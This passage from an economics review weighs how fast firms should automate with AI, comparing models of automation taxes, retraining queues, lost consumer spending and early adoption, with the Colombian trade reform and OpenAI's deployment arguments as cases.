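The model assumes that displaced workers move to undisrupted work at a constant rate α, which reflects the time it takes to find another job or learn another trade. After *t* years, a share e⁻ᵅᵗ of them has yet to move. Lehr and Restrepo infer α from wages. The incomes of Americans who had routine jobs in 1985 (clerical, sales, production, transport and handling work) grew 16 percent less by 2007 than those of comparable workers, a gap equal to about 70 percent of the full relative fall in routine wages. If moving had been easy, most of these people would have avoided the fall, so Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7 percent moved each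 year. At that rate, 76 percent are still in disrupted work after ten years and 58 percent after twenty, leaving retirement aside.

Beraja and Zorzi assume that 10 percent of workers change occupation each year, but their figure includes people who move for reasons unrelated to automation.

With an exit rate of 2.7 percent, the average income of workers on disrupted islands falls 12 percent between 1985 and 2000 and recovers by 2025. Their welfare falls by 1 to 3 percent, depending on how well they can borrow and share the risk of being among the last to leave. Workers elsewhere gain 8 percent.

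The best tax on automation is then 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, after which the government phases it out. In the scenario with the quickest phase-out, it is down to 1 percent by 2020. Lehr and Restrepo derive the rate from this formula, which adds up one term for each island *x*:

τ = Σₓ (ℓₓwₓ / m) × (χₓ / χ̄ − 1) × (−∂ln wₓ / ∂ln k)

- ℓₓwₓ / m compares the wages of everyone on the island with what firms spend on the technology. As people leave the disrupted islands, the tax has fewer people left to help, and the rate falls to zero.
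- χₓ / χ̄ − 1 shows how much more an extra dollar is worth to someone on the island than to the average person. It is large when people have had to cut their spending sharply.
- −∂ln wₓ / ∂ln k is the percentage by which the island's wage falls when firms use 1 percent more of the technology.

If workers can save, the best policy allows no automation for about the first five years, so that they have time to build savings and start looking for other work. For the insurer, this would be like announcing in 2027 that the software will take over from 2033.

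The tax raises the welfare of workers on disrupted islands by 2 to 4 percentage points, enough to turn their loss into a gain, and lowers everyone else's by 1 to 2 points. Only about 28 percent of workers in the model are on disrupted islands, so the losses add up to somewhat more than the gains. The tax is worthwhile only if an extra dollar counts for more when it goes to a displaced worker. It does under Lehr and Restrepo's utilitarian standard, which adds up everyone's well-being, because money does more for people who have less of it. Someone who rejects that standard can still accept Beraja and Zorzi's argument, but it supports a much smaller gain.

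A tax on automation also gives workers less reason to leave the affected jobs. When Lehr and Restrepo account for this, they find that the government should phase the tax out sooner, and in some cases should subsidize automation by 2020. The best tax is also smaller and shorter-lived because American taxes and benefits already provide some insurance.

### Taxing a technology or slowing its progress

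Lehr and Restrepo find that a temporary tax on the use of machines helps, but that slower improvement in the machines generally doesn't. Both would slow automation and keep wages on the disrupted islands higher for longer. In the wage equation, a 1 percent tax has the same effect on pay as a machine that costs 1 percent more to make.

Suppose firms spend $100 million a year on machines. If each machine costs 1 percent more to make, society uses up nearly $1 million more in labor and materials, which cannot be recovered. A 1 percent tax takes almost the same sum from firms, but the government collects it and can hand it back. Society loses only the savings from machines that firms no longer buy. Those savings were small, because a 1 percent tax was enough to cancel them. If purchases fall by 2 percent, or $2 million, and those machines would have saved an average of half a percent of their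 price, the loss is $10,000.

If purchases keep falling in proportion to the tax, the loss grows with the square of the rate, from $40,000 at 2 percent to $1 million at 10 percent. The first few percent therefore protect wages at almost no cost, but each further percent costs more than the one before, until raising the tax is no longer worthwhile. Slower progress, by contrast, costs nearly the full amount from the start.

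In Lehr and Restrepo's model of routine jobs, halving the speed of technical progress lowers welfare by 0.42 percent, even if the government does not tax automation. If the government sets the best tax, faster progress always raises welfare, because the government could reproduce the slower path with a higher tax and collect the revenue too.

Without a tax, faster progress is most likely to be good when workers move to other work quickly, displaced workers don't consume much less than others, and the technology improves slowly at first. If AI took over much office work within a few years and office workers needed decades to move, conditions would be close to the opposite, and slower progress could help if the government did nothing else.

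This means that charging firms for AI that replaces staff would protect incomes better than holding back AI research. There may be other reasons to hold back research, such as safety, which the model does not cover.

### Colombia's trade reform

Lehr and Restrepo apply the same model to a country that quickly removed a trade barrier. Cutting a tariff affects workers in a protected industry much as a cheaper machine affects workers in routine jobs, since both groups suddenly face cheaper competition.

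Before 1990, Colombia's tariffs on manufactured imports averaged 40 percent, and effective rates, which include surcharges and other barriers, reached 75 percent. President César Gaviria's government planned to lower them gradually, but sped up because it doubted that firms would believe in a slow reform and feared that opponents would stop it halfway. By 1992 effective tariffs were about 25 percent in most manufacturing industries, and imports rose from 10 percent of GDP in 1989 to 15 percent in 1993.

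An earlier study of Colombia found that a tariff cut of 10 percentage points lowered an industry's wages by 1 percent relative to other industries. From this, Lehr and Restrepo infer that about 3 percent of workers a year left the exposed jobs. The 3.4 percent of the workforce in those jobs lost 10 to 12 percent in welfare, while everyone else gained 2.4 percent.

In the model, the best policy is an immediate but partial cut, with a quarter of the original protection still in place in 2000. Protection here means tariffs above the level at which they eventually settled. The actual speed of the cuts would have been right only if about 20 percent of workers a year had been able to leave. That is far above any exit rate Lehr and Restrepo estimate, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact 3 percent figure.

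Slowing Colombia's reform would have had only a small benefit. It would have reduced exposed workers' losses by 1 to 2 percentage points and everyone else's gains by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Because the exposed group was so small, a dollar would have to be worth roughly three times as much to its members as to other Colombians for the slower reform to be better overall, based on these rounded figures. The model also doesn't account for the government's reason for hurrying, which was the fear that a slow reform would collapse. Colombia could then have lost some of the gain to the other 96.6 percent of workers.

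### A robot tax that ends when today's workers retire

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, tie a tax on robots to a particular generation of workers. People in their model choose routine or non-routine work before their careers begin and can't switch later. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive.

The government wants to help routine workers, but it can observe only what people earn, not what they could earn. If it pays generously to anyone with a low income, well-paid people can qualify by working less. Someone on $60 an hour earns $30,000 in 500 hours, while someone on $15 needs 2,000 hours. A robot tax narrows the gap between the two wages, which gives well-paid people less reason to cut their hours and lets the government be more generous to people with low wages.

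This reasoning applies only to people who have already chosen their occupation. If the government promised the same help to future routine workers, it would encourage young people to enter jobs that machines are about to take over. In the working version by Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, first issued in 2017 and last revised in 2020, the best robot tax is 5.1 percent in the decade that starts in 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the one after that. It falls to zero once the workers who held routine jobs at the start have retired. Automation raises total tax revenue in this model, so the government doesn't need a robot tax to replace the taxes that displaced workers no longer pay, which was Bill Gates's reason for proposing one.

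A government would find it hard to keep to this plan. In the 2040s there will again be routine workers who are too old to switch, and the government will be tempted to extend the tax for their sake. If young people expect an extension, they have less reason to learn other work.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs begin to think about moving into manual ones. This may happen when AI can replace people across enough cognitive tasks.

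The age of displaced workers also matters, which Lehr and Restrepo's single exit rate does not capture. *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models older workers as completing retraining at 60 percent of the rate of younger ones and giving up work more easily. The best speed takes automation from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual extent in about 13 years when 75 percent of displaced workers are young, and in about 18 years when only 35 percent are. The paper also cites American evidence that AI has so far replaced the work of younger staff more than that of experienced colleagues. If that continues, more displaced workers will still be able to change careers, which weakens the reason Guerreiro and his coauthors give for a tax.

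### What the models take for granted

These models all assume that everyone knows what the technology will eventually be able to do. Lehr and Restrepo, for example, set the eventual cost saving in a disrupted routine job at 30 percent. A government that taxes AI now would have to guess what AI will be able to do. It would also have to distinguish software that replaces staff from software that helps them, which Beraja and Zorzi expect to be harder for AI than for a robot or an automated checkout.

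The models also leave out the possibility that firms start automating too slowly because they learn from each other's early attempts. In that case, the government should subtract the tax from the subsidy that would correct the delay. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that temporarily lowering existing subsidies for automation might be enough.

The three main models understate the case for slowing down because they leave out queues for retraining, which Levy Yeyati studies, and the sales that other firms lose when displaced workers spend less. Those lost sales are why Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also recommend an automation tax.

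Foreign competition can weaken the case for a tax on automation. None of the three main models includes a foreign rival that can automate without paying the tax. This omission may matter little for an insurer whose adjusters have to inspect damaged cars, but a call center could lose its contracts to another country, and then the tax would not protect its staff.

The government also has to act early. In Lehr and Restrepo's account of routine jobs, the tax is highest in the first ten years, when firms spend little on the technology and workers' incomes have not yet reached their lowest point. They could calculate that tax because they had wage data up to 2007 and a 2016 study that followed routine workers over those years. A government in 1985 would have had neither, but would have had to start taxing almost at once.

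## Why fast automation may cost everyone: crowded retraining and lost spending

When a claims adjuster loses her job, she joins a queue for retraining and slows it for everyone else. She also spends less, so the firms she bought from lose sales. Two models from 2026 estimate how large these effects could be, one for the queue and one for the lost sales.

### The same job losses in less time

Levy Yeyati, whose two transitions differ only in speed, assumes that firms will one day automate 35 percent of all work and have already done a tenth of that. The rest follows an S-shaped curve, which mathematicians call logistic:

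da/dt = κ × a × (1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of the eventual automation already in place, and κ sets the speed. Automation rises slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point, and slowly again near the end. The slow transition of 14.6 years has κ = 0.30, and the fast one of 4.4 years has κ = 1.

In a region with a million workers, either path displaces 315,000 people in total. Job losses peak at 26,250 a year after about seven years on the slow path, and at 87,500 a year after a little over two years on the fast path.

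### A queue that slows everyone in it

Retraining takes teachers, places, counselors and time, and governments and firms can add these only gradually. Levy Yeyati writes the number of displaced workers who complete a move into new work each year as

M = Z × (1 − exp(−pU/Z))

- U is the number of people in the queue, whether they are waiting, training or searching.
- Z is capacity, the largest number who can complete the move in a year.
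- p is the rate at which each person finishes when there is no crowding. Levy Yeyati sets it at 1.26 a year, which means an average of nine and a half months per person. The figure comes from federal records of displaced workers who completed a training course and had a job soon afterward.

When few people are waiting, each of them proceeds at close to the full rate. When many are waiting, the number who finish approaches Z and hardly rises any further, however long the queue gets. If the region can place 26,250 people a year, which is Levy Yeyati's main scenario, and nobody gives up, the formula gives these results:

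| People in the queue | Completions per year | Rate per person per year | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,230 | 1.23 | 10 months |
| 26,250 | 18,800 | 0.72 | 17 months |
| 52,500 | 24,100 | 0.46 | 26 months |
| 105,000 | 26,100 | 0.25 | 4 years |

Suppose an insurer adds 100 people to a retraining queue of 26,250. The newcomers finish at a rate of 72 a year, but total completions rise by only 36 a year because people already in the queue complete 36 fewer. Neither the insurer nor the newcomers have a reason to count this loss. Economists call it a congestion externality, and it also occurs when drivers join a busy road and slow each other down.

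### People who stop waiting

A displaced worker in this model can leave the queue and take disability benefits or retire early. Leaving becomes more attractive when the wait is longer or when the jobs she is training for pay less. Wages in those jobs fall when many retrained people arrive at the same time.

Levy Yeyati uses a January 2024 government survey of displaced workers to set how often people give up. About 8 percent of them had apparently left the labor force, ranging from 4 percent of those under 35 to 18 percent of those 55 and over. He uses research on the long-term unemployed after the 2007 recession to set how strongly people react to worse prospects. Ten more weeks of unemployment benefits reduced this group's monthly chance of leaving the labor force from 9.3 percent to about 8.8 percent.

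On the slow path, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labor force for good, a share set to match the survey. On the fast path, 26 percent do. In the region with a million workers, that is about 82,000 people instead of 25,000, although the same number lose their jobs on both paths. If the region can place only half as many people a year, the share who leave rises from 24 to 45 percent.

### How large a gain would justify the speed

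Faster automation also brings its benefits sooner, so it can still be better than slower automation. Levy Yeyati calculates that, if only market output counts, automation must eventually raise labor productivity by 12.0 percent for the earlier benefits to cover the extra costs. About 8.1 points of that make up for the work of people who leave the labor force, and 3.8 points for the time others spend between jobs.

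The threshold is lower if free time counts too. Experiments with job applicants suggest that people value time off work at about 58 percent of the pay they give up. Only 42 percent of the 8.1 points, or 3.4 points, is then a real loss. Adding the 3.8 points for time between jobs gives his welfare threshold of 7.2 percent.

He compares these thresholds with three estimates of how much AI may add to productivity. One is 1.4 percent, based on the hours workers say AI saves them. The other two, 4.1 and 9.4 percent, come from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Only the highest estimate justifies the fast path on the welfare measure, and none does on output. If capacity were twice as large, the thresholds would fall to 3.4 percent for welfare and 5.5 percent for output, and the OECD's lower estimate would also justify the fast path on welfare.

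The OECD's figures date from 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so the eventual gain could well exceed 9.4 percent. But more capable AI would probably also take over more work, which would raise the threshold. If firms eventually automate 45 percent of all work instead of 35 percent, the fast path needs a gain of 9.9 percent for welfare and 17.4 percent for output. If they automate 25 percent, it needs only 3.8 percent for welfare and 4.8 percent for output.

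Less retraining capacity strengthens the case for going slowly only up to a point. At half the main scenario's capacity, the welfare threshold rises to 9.0 percent, but at a sixth it is back down to 7.6 percent. At that level, capacity is so scarce that many people leave the labor force even on the slow path, so slowing down prevents fewer exits.

### When a dismissal costs other workers most

Average earnings in the model are about $1,420 a week, or $73,800 a year. At the busiest moment of the slow path, one more dismissal costs society 2.51 years of earnings, or roughly $185,000, of which $95,000 falls on other people in the queue. A dismissal five years later costs about $90,000, of which $34,000 falls on others. Discounting alone would only reduce the $185,000 to about $152,000, and most of the remaining difference comes from a shorter queue.

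A firm that ignores these costs will dismiss someone at the peak if hurrying gains it even $1,000. Society would do better to wait the five years unless hurrying gains at least $95,000, the difference between the two totals. This assumes that the firm's gain is also society's gain, apart from the costs to workers.

These sums leave out the value of skills useful only in the old job, which workers lose whether automation is fast or slow. They also give no extra weight to a dollar lost by someone short of money, so Beraja and Zorzi's argument about workers who can't borrow would add to the case for automating slowly.

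### How much rests on the assumed capacity

Nobody has measured how many displaced workers the economy can absorb each year. Levy Yeyati's main scenario sets this capacity equal to the peak rate of job loss on the slow automation path, 2.6 percent of the workforce a year. In the U.S. workforce of roughly 170 million, that would be about 4.5 million people a year. The main federal training program trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 program year. Most people who lose a job find another without a formal course, so the program accounts for only a small part of the country's capacity. Even so, the two figures are so far apart that the true capacity could be well above or below the main scenario's.

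Some of the other assumptions have less effect on the welfare threshold. A different queue formula raises it from 7.2 to 7.4 percent, and capacity that grows by 5 percent a year lowers it to 6.5. The output threshold is less stable. The people in the 2024 survey may have given up in a system that was already crowded. If so, workers are more patient than the main scenario assumes, and the output threshold falls from 12.0 to 8.4 percent, below the OECD's higher estimate.

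These figures come from the November 2026 version of the model, whose conclusions are more cautious than those of the first. In February, Levy Yeyati concluded that the best speed of automation is always slower than the market's, and his abstract, which the Inter-American Development Bank published in April, repeats this. The February version left out the extra demand for labor that higher output creates, and he acknowledged that this overstated the case for intervention. The November version compares particular speeds without identifying the best one overall, so it does not support a general rule that markets automate too fast.

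### Why firms ignore the customers they lose

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's March 2026 model, firms that automate too much hurt their own owners as well as their workers.

They imagine a sector with N equal firms. A task costs the wage w if a person does it and c if AI does, so automating it saves s = w − c. The person who loses the work recovers a share η of the lost pay through a new job or benefits. Workers spend a share λ of their income on what the sector sells. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by

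ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

The N firms divide the sector's sales equally, so the firm that automated loses only ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest. Suppose also that each further task is harder to hand to AI than the one before, and that k measures how quickly this cost rises. A firm then stops automating when the saving on the next task no longer covers that cost plus its own small share of the lost sales. If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss. The shares of tasks they automate are

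- each firm for itself: (s − ℓ/N) / k
- all firms together: (s − ℓ) / k

In one example, the wage is 1, AI costs 0.30 per task, displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay, workers spend half their income in the sector, k is 1 and there are seven firms. Automating a task saves a firm 0.70 and reduces the sector's sales by 0.35. Each firm loses only a seventh of those sales, or 0.05, so it automates 0.70 − 0.05 = 65 percent of its tasks. All seven would earn most if each stopped at 35 percent. With a very large number of firms, each automates 70 percent, twice the share that is best for them jointly.

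If each firm had a payroll of $100 million before AI, stopping at 35 percent automation would raise its yearly profit by $6.1 million and leave its current and former workers with a combined income of $75.5 million. At 65 percent, the extra profit would fall to $1.6 million and the workers' income to $54.5 million. With very many firms, the extra profit would disappear.

Even firms that understand the problem do best by automating, whatever their rivals do. A firm that holds back gives up the savings and still loses sales when its rivals' laid-off workers spend less. A company such as Block, the payments firm that laid off about 4,000 people in 2026, loses very little revenue when its former staff cut back, because they spent most of their money elsewhere.

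### Which remedies work in the model

With the numbers from the seven-firm example, the model's formulas give these results:

| Remedy | Share of tasks each firm automates | Jointly best share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| A basic income of any size | 65% | 35% |
| A profit tax at any rate | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Displaced workers recover 65% of their pay, not 30% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
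| Five of the seven firms agree to hold back | 45% for the five, 65% for the others | 35% |
| An automation tax of 30% of the wage | 35% | 35% |

A profit tax takes the same fraction of every possible profit, and a basic income adds the same sum to sales whatever any one firm decides, so neither changes a firm's most profitable choice. An agreement among firms narrows the gap, but each member would earn more by breaking it, and the others can't easily check how much it has automated. A tax on each automated task works because it charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose, which equal ℓ × (1 − 1/N), or 0.30 per task.

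In the model, better jobs or wage insurance for displaced workers halves the gap between how much firms automate and how much automation is worth having. Firms automate slightly more, but the gap narrows because each dismissal does less damage, so more automation is worth having. The model is presented as a case for a tax, but this result gives some support to compensating workers and leaving the pace of automation alone.

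The model's conclusion about basic income depends on how it defines the payment. Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, objects in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that the model defines the payment as one that can't affect firms' decisions, so the result follows from the definition. A regular payment might let people retrain or hold out for a better job, which would raise η. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that their result doesn't cover every kind of basic income. But Santens relies on the finding that Alaska's yearly payment to residents did not change overall employment, which is weak evidence of whether displaced workers find better-paid jobs.

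### How much of the pay workers recover

The example assumes that displaced workers recover only 30 percent of their pay, but American earnings records suggest that they recover considerably more. The men Davis and von Wachter followed earned 75 percent of their former pay in the first year after a layoff in good times and 61 percent after one in a recession. If workers recover 75 percent, firms in the example automate 68 percent of tasks when 58 percent would be best. If they recover 61 percent, firms automate 67 percent when about half would be best. Both gaps are much smaller than in the original example.

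Past layoffs may be a poor guide to the effects of fast automation. When retraining is crowded, workers go longer without pay and more of them leave work for good, so they recover a smaller share of their pay. Other firms then lose more sales from each layoff because laid-off workers spend less. The mechanisms in the two models therefore reinforce each other, although neither model includes both.

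The argument reverses if displaced workers end up better paid than before, because automation then adds to sales and rivals get most of the benefit. If displaced workers earn 20 percent more in their new jobs, for example, firms automate 71 percent of tasks when 80 percent would be best, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think such pay gains are unlikely, since displaced workers have usually lost pay.

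The basic model also holds the wage constant, though automation would probably push it down. If the wage falls from 1 to 0.80, firms in the example automate 46 percent of tasks while the best share is 22 percent, so the gap narrows from 30 percentage points to 24. It closes completely only when people earn barely more than the AI costs, which would be a poor outcome for workers.

### Where the owners' money goes

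The most doubtful assumption is that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spent half, firms in the example would automate 61 percent of tasks instead of 65. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider it cautious to model a single sector, because layoffs in one industry also cut spending in others. That is true of workers' spending, but the model doesn't track where the money saved by automation goes.

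Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* covers the effect of lost spending on a whole economy. In one example, workers receive 60 percent of national income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. If AI cuts the workers' share to 5 percent, output falls by nearly half, even though prices drop by 30 percent. Output falls because nobody invests what the owners save. Normally, more saving lowers interest rates, and firms borrow the money to build things, which replaces the lost spending.

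Investment can't fill the gap if interest rates have no room to fall. In Imas's example, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent, which is unrealistic. But the example's fall to 5 percent is extreme, and rich people tend to find new things to buy. Imas expects weak demand to slow growth but probably not shrink the economy. The lost-sales argument is therefore strongest in a deep slump, when central banks have already cut rates as far as they can. Layoffs also cost workers the most in those years.

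Even if total spending holds up, automation can leave people with less to consume. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models an economy in which prices and wages adjust freely, so there is no shortage of customers. Consumption still falls in the long run if automation mainly replaces low-paid work, makes it harder to move into skilled jobs, makes existing equipment obsolete early and enriches only a few owners. It rises if productivity gains are larger, less equipment becomes obsolete and ownership is spread across more households. Based on rough American data, the present economy is near the boundary between these two cases. Bayraktar chose the unfavorable case as a stress test, not a forecast.

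Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also measure losses in dollars. Firms in their model always sell everything they produce, so lower spending reduces prices rather than output. People who still have a good income can then buy more, and the model's total of profits and wages leaves out this gain. Cheaper goods would not make up for a lost job, but they weaken the claim that everybody loses.

There is no direct evidence of the effect so far. Its distinctive sign would be falling profits across an industry while its firms lay off large numbers of people, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs have not yet been large enough for this.

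The tax might also be needed only temporarily. According to a short summary by Soranarak (2026), *Paper Review*, a June revision of the model adds that the tax loses its purpose once AI is so cheap and capable that full automation is best for everyone jointly. The March formulas are consistent with this. If k in the example falls from 1 to 0.35, the share firms choose to automate and the jointly best share both reach 100 percent, leaving no excess to tax. Workers would then need an income from another source.

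### Firms that would rehire if others did

In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) start from the same lost sales but reach a different conclusion about policy. They consider local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that already use AI and must decide whether to keep a team of specialists alongside it. A team lets the firm charge more and spend less of each sales dollar on AI fees, but the firm must pay the team's salaries even when business is slow.

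Suppose a studio keeps 70 cents of each sales dollar with a team and 50 cents without one, and the team costs $2 million a year. The team pays for itself if sales reach $10 million. If all local firms keep their teams, their staff spend enough to give each firm sales of $12 million. Each firm then earns $6.4 million, and one that dismissed its team would earn $6 million. If all firms dismiss their teams, sales drop to $9 million and each earns $4.5 million. If only one firm rebuilt its team, it would earn $4.3 million, so none does.

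Either situation can last, and which one a town ends up in depends partly on what firms expect. If they expect local demand to shrink, they cut staff, which shrinks demand. Local ownership doesn't remove the problem, because AI fees still leave the region.

A temporary scheme can be enough to restore specialist teams. Banerjee and Wang propose that firms without teams pay firms that keep them until the teams are back, at no cost to taxpayers. If too few teams are left, rebuilding them costs more than it brings in, and the best policy is to let automation continue. Their argument also depends on specialists working with AI delivering better value than AI alone, which may stop being true as AI improves.

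The two kinds of trap need different remedies. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a firm would rehire its specialists once its market recovered, so the payments can stop. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the firm would not rehire, and ending the tax while displaced workers were still losing pay would let excess automation return.

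## The case for automating sooner

Slowing automation also costs money, and people who want to speed it up argue that workers bear some of that cost. The costs of delay are harder to see than job losses from automation, because nobody can identify the customers who would have paid less or the people who would have found work at firms that better software allowed to grow.

AI companies make this case most openly. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) argues that AI about as capable as 2025 systems "should diffuse everywhere" with few new rules, although "the economic transition may be very difficult in some ways." In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) name "accelerate the economy" as one of OpenAI's three main goals, but add that they don't want to automate everything. Osborne (2026), a former British finance minister who now runs OpenAI's program for governments,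 warns in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that countries that make little use of AI may fall behind "in ways that will be difficult to reverse." US government policy already aims to speed AI up.

Some free-market writers want governments to stay out of the way. *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (Basharzad, 2026) replies to "We Must Act Now," a letter whose signatories range from Joseph Stiglitz to Tyler Cowen. Doing nothing is closer to letting firms set the pace of automation than to speeding them up.

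### What a year of delay costs

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) reviews studies in which people who used AI finished tasks in writing, customer support, programming, accounting, law and translation 15 to more than 50 percent faster. The least experienced workers gained the most, so they would lose the most from a delay. But the job losses the review reports are also mainly in entry-level work.

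For the insurer with 1,000 claims staff, suppose that the software can already do 400 of the jobs in 2027. Each year in which people keep doing that work costs $31.2 million in wages. The four paths then compare as follows, before the cost of the software:

| Path | Wages paid for work the software could do | People dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Early and abrupt | None | 400 |
| Early and gradual | $129 million | None |
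| Late and abrupt | $187 million | 400 |
| Late and gradual | $316 million | None |

The case for automating sooner is most attractive if the insurer relies on attrition, because starting early then costs $58 million less than waiting six years and requires no dismissals. But this assumes that the software works in 2027, and it shifts the burden to about 400 people the insurer would otherwise have hired.

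Society as a whole loses less than the table suggests, because the adjusters receive the wages. Competition would probably lead insurers to pass some of the savings on to policyholders, who could spend them on other things. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* notes that computers took over much clerical and factory work, yet people spend only a small fraction of their money on them. If AI follows the same course, most spending will still go elsewhere, and some of it will pay for human work. Automating sooner is worthwhile only if the gain is large enough, and in Levy Yeyati's main scenario the fast path needs an eventual productivity gain of 7.2 percent.

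### Capability that firms don't use

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines an overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. To measure it, OpenAI counted the text its models generate while working out an answer, which grows with the difficulty of the question. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of this text as the median user. Even at companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, 19 percent of active users had never used its data analysis tool.

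These figures show that people use ChatGPT differently, but not that light users are missing out. Someone who wants a letter proofread doesn't need seven times more reasoning. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* also objects that these numbers can't establish an effect on productivity, let alone a causal one. OpenAI also has a financial interest in people using more AI.

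Better evidence of a gap comes from Furman (2026), who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers with a staff of about 35. He estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* that about ten people with AI could now do most of what that staff did. He doesn't recommend the cut, and he treats whether AI should replace the staff as a separate and more important question. The White House also has no competitor that could force the change.

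The longer a private firm waits to automate, the more unused capability builds up. If software becomes able to do 40 more of an insurer's claims jobs every year, and about 55 people leave each year anyway, ordinary departures can cover each year's reduction. If the insurer waits six years, rivals could force it to cut 240 jobs at once, far more than a year's departures could cover.

Economists have raised a similar worry with Kevin Warsh, chair of the US Federal Reserve. They told him that AI use is "wide but shallow" and that white-collar workers may face a "China shock," according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). The original China shock was the surge of Chinese imports after about 2000, which hit many American factory towns within a few years. But if firms set the pace of adoption, they can also close the gap gradually, and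 we can't tell from arithmetic alone whether firms that wait cut jobs more abruptly.

### Learning by using the tools

Workers may need to work with AI tools to learn which tasks to give them. Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) reports Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, as saying that employees tend to give AI tasks that are either too small, such as a web search, or far too big. Practice is the obvious way to find tasks of the right size, and a firm that adopts the software later also delays that practice.

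In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect, and linked their answers to employment records. Where employers encouraged chatbot use and offered training, more people used them, the gaps in use between demographic groups narrowed, and new job tasks appeared. That supports the claim that people learn through use. But the effect on earnings was close to zero, so by 2024 the new tasks had brought neither the harm that critics of AI expect nor a visible reward.

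Learning by doing can also be a reason not to automate soon. Furman's post is partly about young economists who learn their trade by doing work that AI can now do. If an insurer gives all its simple claims to software, its junior adjusters may learn much more about the software than about claims.

### OpenAI's argument for early, gradual deployment

OpenAI's best-known argument for an early start, made in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), is that society needs time to adjust. The company planned to release increasingly powerful systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It reasoned that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one." People could see what the systems do, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. If OpenAI kept its systems in the laboratory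 until they were far more capable, society would have to adjust to everything at once.

The company has since repeated the argument. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that society and technology "co-evolve, and that requires time." He is less sure that people are getting enough time. In December 2025 he told the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon that he worried about "the rate of change," Fortune (2025) reports.

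The argument supports small steps but doesn't establish how far apart they should be. In Levy Yeyati's model, a displaced worker needs months to move into new work even without a queue. AI companies can release several stronger AI models in that time. OpenAI also decides only when to release a model, while its customers decide how many people to dismiss.

Gradual deployment can mean holding a system back. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. Altman now calls that worry misplaced. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, responds that the staged release was already gradual deployment and that many safety experts welcomed it given what people knew then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

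OpenAI has allowed for exceptions. In 2023 it said it would change its plans if the harm from releasing systems, including economic disruption, began to outweigh the benefits. Altman and Pachocki want an international body that could slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposes limits on superintelligence. The two recent exceptions apply to building more powerful systems, so they would do little for an adjuster whose employer can already replace her with today's software.

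### Can society learn about the harm before it happens?

Two papers from 2024 mathematically model the choice between early and late adoption and reach different conclusions. Both include job losses among the possible harms of AI.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to AI. AI may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that have switched would then be unable to go back. A sector should adopt AI once

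extra output this year > μ × λ × η × C

- μ is the probability that AI will turn out to be harmful. It starts at 20 percent in their example and falls every year that nothing bad happens.
- λ is the chance that the harm appears in a given year, if it is coming at all. They set it at 5 percent.
- η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, here 50 percent.
- C is the present value of what the sector loses if it is stuck.

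In the least vulnerable sector, the damage would cancel all of AI's output, and C is 50 times the sector's yearly output with the old technology. The right-hand side therefore starts at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 50, or 25 percent of a year's output. AI has no advantage at first and gains one slowly, so the sector should wait. If AI raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, then under the formula, the first sectors switch after about 18 years and the last after about 40. If AI raises growth to 3.8 percent, the first switch after about 9 years, but the last wait almost 60, because more capable AI also does more damage.

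Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the harm by waiting, however few sectors use AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that the harm appears only in real use and is more likely to appear when AI is used more widely.

Suppose a year of AI use brings $10 million in benefits but also does $20 million in damage if AI is harmful, and the chance that it is harmful is 60 percent. The expected result of a single year is a loss of $2 million. Starting can still be worthwhile if a year of full use shows whether AI is harmful and the government can then stop. In that case, the second year brings $10 million with a probability of 40 percent and otherwise nothing, for an expected gain of $4 million. Over the two years, the expected gain is $2 million, ignoring interest. If nobody can stop, the second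 year loses another $2 million on average, and the expected loss over the two years is $4 million.

Gans compares the best first-year use of AI with what it would be if nobody could learn anything:

| | Society can stop using AI | Society can't stop using AI |
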